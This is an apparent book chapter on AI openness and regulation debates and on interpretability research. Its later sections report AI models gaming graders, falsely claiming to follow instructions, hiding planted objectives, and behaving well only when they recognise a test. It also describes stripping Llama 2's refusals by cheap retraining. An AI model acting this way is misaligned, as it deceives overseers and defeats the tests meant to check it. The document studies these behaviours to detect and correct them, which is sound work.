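In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed developing the core of his AI in the open, the way volunteers develop Linux, with code that anyone could read and improve. He argued that a clever idea attracts more programmers to an open project, while a closed team has to do all the work on it alone. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that a private team would do the work instead. He now thought the work might take fewer resources than he had expected.

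Adrian Tymes had offered to help write Flare, a programming language planned for the AI, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for the notes. On 19 April 2001, many months later, Tymes told the Extropians that he was still waiting. He argued that publishing everything, in enough detail for a stranger to build the system, was "a practical prerequisite" for building it, because one person working alone on something so complex would never finish. He also argued that people can believe a design in their heads is complete when it isn't, and that writing it out exposes the gaps. Tymes had once posted a calculator for plasma engines to the list and only then noticed an error in it. Nobody else had reported the error, so his example is better evidence for writing things out than for having many readers.

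Yudkowsky replied within half an hour that the institute had one full-time worker, who was busy with Friendly AI. Tymes answered that it would stay that way until Yudkowsky let others help, and asked for running code, or at least an outline with no "undefined magic happens here" bits. That night Brian Atkins wrote that Flare was useful but not essential. The institute planned to start coding its AI in another language late that year, he added, but it never released one.

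In July a subscriber called Reason asked why the institute didn't start an open-source project. Yudkowsky gave three reasons:

- Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix.
- Volunteers want to see running code that does something interesting, and an AI might need a great deal of work before it did anything.
- The early stages would need a very tightly knit team.

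All three reasons are practical, and none concerns misuse. In a 2016 email that Willison (2024) quoted, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easier for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer. In 2018 the institute, by then called MIRI, also decided to keep most of its new research private by default.

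Tymes turned out to be wrong about companies that could afford large teams. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, then the most capable model available, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and training method. But OpenAI had built on other people's published work, including the transformer, a network design that Google researchers described in 2017.

### Hibbard's case for a public regulator

The critique that Hibbard posted in May 2003 began with politics. His argument goes roughly like this:

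1. The most powerful AIs will run on computers that cost billions of dollars, which only wealthy organisations can afford.
2. Those organisations, not their researchers, will choose what the AIs value. Companies will choose profit, and governments will choose political and military power.
3. Well-meaning researchers can't prevent this, because the organisations can hire them, buy their work or seize it.
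4. Only a strong public movement, acting through elected government and an agency that monitors AI development, can make the owners protect everyone's interests.

He was answering *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky (2001) had argued that the brightest researchers would run the most advanced projects, so a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. Yudkowsky compared a law on Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into cleanly separated parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose compliance a court could check.

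In his reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky also denied that there was anything to fight over. He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it fair ones. In his view, people who wanted selfish values would not understand AI well enough to take over the world, though they might destroy it by accident. He offered no evidence that technical skill and good character go together, and Hibbard's whole case assumed that they often don't.

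Goertzel pointed out that regulation and peer review could help if AI developed gradually, but there might be no time for either if one program suddenly improved itself. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and any such sudden improvement. He thought that films had prepared the public to demand action, and that whistle-blowers would expose secret projects. Having to hide their computers and staff would also slow outlaw projects. In 2003, however, he did not want regulation yet, because it would only have hindered research.

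### A draft rule and the replies

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one rule in enough detail to enforce it. Hibbard answered three days later, admitting that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. His rule covered any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second, and he guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only value, in the form of the learned recogniser he had already proposed. He allowed exemptions for harmless uses.

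In the strict version of his plan, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build machines above the limit. In the looser version, the government could also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that their work complied. Powerful chips would detect when they were part of a large cluster and stop working unless they had an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would create international inspectors like those for nuclear energy.

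He put the limit for a single chip at N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. With the smaller M, this gives:

10¹⁵ / 10³ = 10¹² operations per second

He thought this would be plenty for home use. Today a single Nvidia H100, the type of chip Meta used to train Llama 3.1, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which reaches the limit for a whole machine. The graphics processor in a recent iPhone exceeds 10¹², so shops could not sell the phone freely under one of Hibbard's options.

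Yudkowsky objected that the rule would lead to the tiny mannequins. He also attacked the people who would pass it, writing that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, had already told Hibbard that the public did not deserve his faith, since most Americans believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map. Hibbard put extracts from both messages on his website as evidence of contempt for democracy. Because he chose them himself, they may make SL4 sound more scornful than it was.

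Atkins's complaint is irrelevant, because voters don't have to inspect AI designs any more than they inspect nuclear reactors, a comparison Hibbard had made earlier that month. Yudkowsky had a better argument, since a mistake in a compulsory design would affect every project at once. But this is an objection to telling developers what to build, not to making them disclose what they are doing. In his 2006 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky himself gave the example of a law requiring researchers to report their Friendliness strategies publicly. He thought such laws might be enough if the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

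That May, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how the institute's design would be enforced without governments, and whether the institute meant to take over the world before governments could react. The two sides later moved closer together. Hibbard became a research associate at MIRI in December 2012, according to his online list of his work, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to track every AI chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. An Extropians message of June 2002 had proposed tracking both hardware purchases and competent AI researchers.

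### The case for open-source AGI

By 2008 Hibbard wanted open designs as well as regulation. His workshop paper *Open Source AI* compared AI developers to politicians, because both make decisions on behalf of other people. The public needs to see what politicians do in order to catch those who serve themselves, and Hibbard thought the same would be true of developers. An open design would also let many people look for errors, including errors in any proof that the AI was friendly.

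Goertzel had also begun working in the open on OpenCog, a project the institute had helped to found. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) quoted the open-source programmers' saying, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Goertzel and Pitt distrusted elite groups that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They also doubted that secrecy would keep bad people from getting an AI, since outsiders could take it by force, a member could defect, or someone could corrupt the leaders.

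They accepted that terrorists might copy an open project and turn it into something destructive. They observed that terrorist groups had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already available, apparently because few of their members could turn it into working technology. But they admitted nobody could say how much protection this lack of skill gave. It would give less if the AI could do the engineering itself.

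Goertzel and Pitt also wanted a community of AGIs to keep one another in check, which would be easier if each could read the others' knowledge. Cyc's logical sentences would be ideal for this, but they noted that most AGI researchers doubted such a system could become very intelligent. OpenCog therefore combined readable logic with parts that worked more like a neural network. Publishing all its code would not have made those network-like parts as easy to read as the logic.

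They thought a ban on AGI was unlikely, partly because nobody could define the point where ordinary software became dangerous. Legislators have since avoided that problem by setting thresholds for the amount of computing used in training.

### Who owns the strongest models

Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful AIs. In late 2026 the strongest public models belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights secret and have stronger unreleased models. Hibbard had imagined a computer costing $5 billion. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware of the largest AI supercomputer in early 2025, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $7 billion. They also found that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers had risen from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Hibbard had expected democratic governments to have far greater technological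 resources than anyone else, but in AI they don't.

The best models with published weights are some months behind the best closed models and come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2. OpenAI and Meta have published weights too. All these companies train the models privately and publish only the result, so this is not the open development that Tymes and Goertzel had in mind.

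### What the law now makes developers disclose

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that give outsiders some information about these models:

| Law | What the largest developers must disclose | Who can look further |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and critical incidents within 15 days | State officials, who receive summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
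| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | State regulators, with whom developers must register |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar safety information | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | A public summary of the training data, and reports of serious incidents to the authorities | The European Commission, which can test the model itself |

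The safety framework is the company's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California also protects employees who report such risks, which makes Hibbard's whistle-blowers part of the system. However, it lets companies black out trade secrets and security details. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits.

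The European Commission's powers come closest to those of Hibbard's inspectors. The Commission can demand documents, appoint outside experts and request access to a model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it does not have inspectors permanently in the design teams, and none of the four laws specifies which values developers should give an AI.

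Yudkowsky's comparison with modular code still applies because companies write their own frameworks. A company can publish and follow a careful procedure without understanding its model. An auditor can catch the company skipping a test it promised to run, but may not be able to tell whether that test would reveal a harmful goal.

Thresholds based on computing power can also miss capable models. A standard estimate of the computing needed for training is:

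operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ but above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, beyond which the EU presumes that a model could pose a risk to society as a whole and applies stricter duties. Kimi K2 has more weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so its total is about 3 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. The Commission can still apply the stricter duties to such a model if it judges it capable enough.

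### What outsiders can do with published weights

Anyone with suitable computers can run a published network, record its activations and change its weights without asking the company. Young used this access to read the reasoning of 12 models as well as their answers. Outsiders usually get a secret model's answers and at most a summary of its reasoning.

The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two sets of tests. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

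Having many readers helps less with weights than with Linux source code, because the trillion numbers in Kimi K2 have no labels. Mahoney thought that editing the training data and retraining the network would be as useful as looking inside it, but outsiders usually can't do that either, because most companies that publish weights keep the data private. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the data and training code for its OLMo models. A researcher can search that text for the source of a false claim, but still has to experiment on the network to find out how the weights represent it.

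## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Experiments of this kind have grown into a field called interpretability, with teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers can now find many of the concepts that a network represents, and they can sometimes trace the steps behind a single answer. But nobody can fully explain how a large network works, and simpler methods work as well or better for several practical tasks.

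The field began with networks that classify pictures. These networks are made of simple units called neurons, and Dario Amodei (2025) recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers found individual neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars. A car neuron took some of its input from wheel neurons and responded when the wheels were below the body. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a group of connected parts that does a job like this. When Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, they began looking inside language models too. A few neurons in those models were just as easy to interpret, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words.

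### More concepts than neurons

The likely cause of the jumble is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern of values across many neurons instead of having a neuron to itself. Researchers call a concept that the network represents in this way a feature. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
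|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When a text is only about cats, the neurons hold (1, 0). To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies these values by the feature's own numbers, adds up the results and treats anything negative as zero:

- cats: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
- law: 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which counts as 0
- rain: 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.87) = −0.5, which counts as 0

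The answer is exactly right. If the text is about both cats and the law, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the same sums give about 0.5 for cats, 0.5 for law and 0 for rain, which are the right features at half strength. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out. The scheme works because most concepts are absent from most texts, and a layer with thousands of neurons has room for a huge number of patterns that barely overlap.

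Law and rain both give neuron 1 a value of −0.5, so someone who looks only at that neuron can't tell them apart. Mahoney's word associations were hard to edit for the same reason.

### Separating the features

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere began using sparse autoencoders to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that they train on the activations of the first:

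1. They run a large amount of text through the language model and record one layer's activations for each token, a list x of several thousand numbers.
2. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero.
3. It rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's pattern by its strength and adding up the results.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following as small as possible:

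(distance between x and the rebuilt x)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

5. A person or another AI model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a label.

The constant λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. In the example above, a good autoencoder would represent (0.5, 0.87) as cats at 1 and law at 1, because those two patterns add up to it exactly. But if the training text contained many articles about animal law, the autoencoder might learn a single feature for "cats and law" because one feature incurs a smaller penalty than two, and the formula doesn't determine which answer is true.

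Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including ones for hesitation and for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean that most have not yet been found.

Researchers also struggle to tell whether the features are real, because nobody has a list of the true ones. The 2026 conference paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoided this problem by using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features.

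### Tracing an answer

An attribution graph shows which features led to an answer and how they affected one another. Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* in 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. It works like this:

1. The researchers train a replacement model, a copy of the network in which 30 million features take the place of the neurons.
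2. They run one prompt through the original and the copy. Where the activations differ, they add a correction, which they can't interpret.
3. They hold fixed the network's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one token to another. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then, in simplified form:

effect = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

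4. They draw the features as points and the effects as arrows, discard the weak ones, and group features with similar meanings.
5. They suppress a group of features in the original network to check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it had worked this out or memorised it, and the graph showed both. One path led from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, while a shortcut went straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

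Researchers found an intermediate step inside a learned system, changed it, and got the answer that the changed step should produce. This is close to what Waser and Ratcliff meant by debugging.

Using the same method, the researchers unexpectedly found that Claude sometimes planned its rhymes in advance. When they gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planning in only about half of the poems they tried, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed it.

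These examples come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well, and even there it captured only a small part of what the network did. The method can't explain the attention patterns, because it takes them as given. Lindsey and colleagues warned that if they looked for a dangerous mechanism and found nothing, there would be "a significant chance we just missed the problem".

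In May 2025 Anthropic released free software for drawing these graphs, announced in *Open source circuit tracing*. Anyone can use it on several popular models with published weights, so outsiders now have more to work with than the trillion unlabelled numbers.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

OpenAI has tried training networks under the kind of restriction that Thompson says makes engineers' designs readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

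The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the text. The circuit still did the task when the researchers froze the rest of the network at its average values, but the network did the task badly when they froze only the circuit.

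Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose that an opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After 20 tokens, a list inside another list has two opening brackets and an average of 0.1, while a simple list has one and an average of 0.05. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has also fallen to 0.05, so the network should mistake it for a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit before they had seen it, and when they tried long lists, the model made it. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

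The sparse models, though easier to read, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect such networks ever to match the most capable ones. They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They also said that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

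*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and reports that many of the surviving weights have meanings that researchers can state and test one weight at a time. This is not true of ordinary networks. Wilson had said in 2005 that powerful learning techniques were difficult or impossible to combine with clean interactions between parts. OpenAI's result shows that people can combine them in small models, and roughly how large the trade-off is.

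### When a simpler method wins

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 it checked whether they were useful for a practical job. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users who were asking for something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which computes a score directly from the model's activations:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

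Researchers trained a probe on about 4,000 requests labelled harmful or harmless, then tested each method on 3,850 others. Some of these used new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to accept a harmful request. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The simple probe was nearly perfect on unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples, and a combination of about 20 fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team had expected the features to do well there, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be harder to mislead. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder was probably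 discarding information that mattered.

The autoencoders did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, a flaw much like the difference in weather in the tank story. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could find flaws of this kind. They had hoped for a different result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described how promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a good alternative.

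After these results, DeepMind's team made research on autoencoders a lower priority. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

A probe also reads the network's internal state, so one method of looking inside the network failed here while another worked. But a probe can only detect what researchers have already thought to look for, and it has to be trained on labelled examples. An investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no such examples.

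### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues held a contest in which four teams investigated a model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in a reward model and to hide that it was doing so. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found this hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

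The result seems to favour examining the network's internals, but the winning teams had the training data as well as the weights. They used sparse autoencoders, techniques for eliciting revealing outputs from the model, and searches of the data. The result therefore doesn't show that reading the network was what helped, or how a team with only the weights or only the data would have done. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from luck or skill.

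A larger experiment used AI investigators, which can repeat the search many times. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 by giving it 14 hidden behaviours in four different ways. One version secretly favoured Russia's interests, for instance, and another praised everything that Anthropic's researchers did. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right:

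| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes many varied text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a vector intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had received the stronger training against confession, these tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. No tool helped much with the hardest group.

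In some cases the investigator had good evidence and failed to use it. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The autoencoder helped more with a model that was biased against AI regulation. The investigator discovered this bias in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, but in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Two of the outside tools succeeded in 15 of 16.

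These models may be easier to investigate than one whose problem arose on its own. Their makers added each behaviour with brief extra training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the network. An unwanted goal that developed over months of training might be spread across more of it. On the other hand, the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a better one might use the same tools more effectively.

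### Changing facts

Mahoney's definition of opacity covers editing a network as well as reading it, and researchers have tried to change single facts inside one. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method that made a GPT model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They garbled a landmark's name in the input, then restored the original activations one location at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The most important activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. They then changed the weights there so that the tower's activation pattern produced "Rome" instead of "Paris".

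The edit also affects other inputs. In simplified form, the change to another input's result is:

(new result − old result) × overlap with the edited pattern

An input whose pattern doesn't overlap with the tower's keeps its old result, while an input with an overlap of 0.2 has its result moved a fifth of the way towards the new one. Meng and colleagues chose the edit to disturb typical inputs as little as possible, but most patterns overlap at least slightly because of superposition.

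Other researchers soon found further problems with editing facts in a model's weights. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to where an edit would work best. The same year Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether edited models drew the right conclusions from a new fact. After an edit that gives someone a new brother, for example, a model should also change its answer about their parents' children, but the edited models often failed to make such changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues made many edits one after another and found that the model gradually forgot the earlier ones, then suddenly lost much of its general ability.

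Ratcliff could have corrected the entry on poison ivy without this difficulty. A network may store even the consequences of a fact separately from the fact itself.

### Changing behaviour

Researchers have had more success changing a model's general tendencies than changing individual facts. They call this steering, and usually do it by adding a pattern to the activations while the model runs, as Lindsey did with the bread vector. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and the model brought up the bridge in conversations about unrelated subjects.

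The most useful example so far came from a safety check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's usual black-box tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector that represented awareness of being tested, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. This change inside the network partly fixed the tests, which had missed the misbehaviour.

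The 8% figure is inexact because steering can also create misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

Runjin Chen and colleagues used similar patterns, which they called persona vectors, to measure and control character traits in two small models. Their 2025 study covered three traits: evil, flattery and making things up. For each trait, an AI model wrote instructions to display it and instructions to avoid it. The researchers then computed:

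persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The researchers then trained the models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. The further a model's activations moved along a vector, the more the model displayed the corresponding trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but also damaged the model's general knowledge. Adding the vector during training and removing it at the end worked better. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training pushed the weights less in that direction.

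Researchers could also use the vectors to predict, before training, which examples would produce a trait. They found some examples this way that an AI model had read and judged harmless.

However, prompting usually works better than steering when someone only wants a model to talk about a certain subject or in a certain style. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared many steering methods in 2025, and ordinary prompting beat all of them. Steering is most useful when people doubt that the model will cooperate.

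### Putting activations into words

By 2026 Anthropic had a way of turning activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow the second to succeed, which it measures by:

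share explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error from always guessing the average)

The share began at 0.3 to 0.4, after both copies had practised on summaries of text, and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as really being a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

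In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question.

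The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurred over several tokens was more likely to be true. When the researchers used an edited description to steer the model from a planned rhyme of "rabbit" to "mouse", it worked only about half the time.

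The method produces something like the readable account that Ratcliff wanted, but a separately trained translator writes it. Training checks the translator against the activations, which no one can do for a model's ordinary account of itself. The translator's descriptions can still be wrong, even when they are fluent.

### Interpretability in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's system cards now include evidence from inside the model. For the April 2026 *System Card* on Claude Mythos Preview, the company searched the model for internal signs of deception and of awareness that it was being tested. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the features Anthropic examined had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

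Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell one case from that card. During training, Mythos Preview had to write a program without using macros, which are shortcuts for repeated instructions. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader, but nothing the model wrote mentioned this.

The later card for *Claude Fable 5* also cites interpretability in its assessment of the model's goals and behaviour. Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm that summarised the card, reports that in programming tasks with a high risk of cheating, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, which the model almost never put into words. In 6% of episodes, it exploited the grading.

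Nobody can check such a percentage directly, because there is no independent record of what a model is aware of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure by changing the conditions. It flagged tests much more often than ordinary use, and rewriting a test to be more realistic lowered the rate. It flagged only two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and in both the user was designing tests for AI. The measure therefore rises and falls when it should, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

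### Mahoney's test

Several of these experiments help to show whether trained networks are opaque by Mahoney's definition, though most compare working inside the network with working on its outputs or its prompt, not on its training data:

| Job | Working inside | The alternative | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the Russian answers | Descriptions of activations | Searching the training data without a clue | Working inside |
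| Finding harmful training examples | Persona vectors | An AI model that reads the text | Each caught some that the other could miss |
| Testing a model that recognises tests | Steering | More tests of the same kind | Working inside |
| Finding a planted behaviour | Autoencoders and steering | Varied prompts | The alternative |
| Correcting a fact and its consequences | Editing weights | Stating the fact in the prompt | The alternative |

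One clear success is enough to show that a system is not opaque in Mahoney's sense. The Russian answers come close to being one, because the researchers learned what to search for from a rough description of the network's state. They found the problem by looking inside the network, as Waser had expected. But the fault was in the training data, and that was the best place for developers to correct it, as Mahoney had recommended.

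The evidence for editing networks is weaker. Steering can strengthen or weaken a broad tendency in a model, but no one has shown that changing weights by hand is generally a better way to correct what a network has learned than retraining it on better data.

### How far researchers expect to get

In 2017 the investor Peter McCluskey argued on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that people exaggerated how mysterious neural networks were. He wrote that someone can write down any decision a network makes as a sum of perhaps 20 or 1,000 terms. He thought networks were hard to understand mostly because of how much information they contain, as with the tax code. If a network denied a prisoner parole, he thought it should be fairly easy to show that every factor in the decision was somewhat sensible to consider.

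People can understand a formula by reading it if its terms have names. A parole program might use a prisoner's age and number of convictions, and anyone can see what those contribute. In a language model the intermediate terms are neurons in superposition, so a reader could have a complete and accurate formula and still not know what its terms represent. McCluskey anticipated part of this problem. He listed what people want from an explanation, including that it fit in their working memory and leave out whatever doesn't matter in the case at hand. He thought that some of these demands might be as hard to meet as building human-level AI. Researchers have used features and graphs in the past few years to try to meet them by leaving out most of the network.

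MIRI asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system and how much from the tools for viewing it. The tools mattered in the work of Lindsey and colleagues, who found their raw graphs of little use until they had built an interactive program for exploring them.

Amodei was much more hopeful in April 2025. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it would work like a medical scan, a routine check that finds a wide range of faults even in very advanced AI. But he worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

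The results from *AuditBench*, published ten months later, fell far short of that goal. With ten guesses allowed, the investigator found the planted behaviour in only 22% of its attempts on the hardest group of models, averaged over all the tools. Investigators with the natural language autoencoders, which came out later, were better than those with other tools at finding the cause of the misbehaviour in Marks's model, and could do so without its training data. This is progress, but on a single model whose problem researchers had created.

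Nanda had once shared the hope that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from 2025, he explained why he had given it up. An AI can fake good behaviour, he agreed, but the tools for reading its internals have errors that are just as fundamental. He recommended using many imperfect checks together. If behavioural tests miss half of all problems and internal checks miss three-quarters, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss:

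0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

The combination misses 37.5%, which is better than either check alone but far short of the 99.9% reliability that Nanda suggested as a standard for stopping a catastrophe. The improvement is smaller if both checks tend to fail on the same problems.

That December he announced that DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on specific safety problems where it could measure success. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised his view of the field's most ambitious goal as "probably dead". In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic who had left the subject out of a 2021 list of important safety problems called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter argued that researchers who insist on practical results within ten years may miss the important discoveries, because nobody could have said in advance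 how Newton's or Darwin's work would be useful.

In 1998, Yudkowsky wanted programmers to understand every part of a mind before they wrote it. Researchers now have only partial access, and getting it takes a lot of work. A trained person needs an hour or two to understand an attribution graph for one prompt, when the method works at all. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. At an hour and a half each, a million circuits would take one person working full time about 750 years.

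AI systems could do much of that work, and Amodei's colleagues already use them to label features. Nanda excluded this possibility from his forecast. He said he felt unable to predict what would happen if many AI systems as capable as human researchers worked on the problem, which he thought might well happen before superintelligence.

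## How well the lists forecast, and what that shows about forecasting

Nanda would not guess what many highly capable AI systems might achieve in research. People on the lists were seldom so cautious, though they rarely attached a date or a probability to their predictions. Deep learning has since provided enough evidence to judge some of their claims. Several people foresaw that powerful AI would be opaque, but fewer predicted how developers would build it. The sample is too small, and too easily chosen in hindsight, to show who had forecasting skill.

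### What to score

To score the lists' forecasts fairly, we need claims that have a known author and date and could have been proven wrong by now. Many memorable statements could not have been. For example, Waser wrote that people should be able to understand and debug anything "given sufficient time". No failure could refute this claim, because researchers might always need more time.

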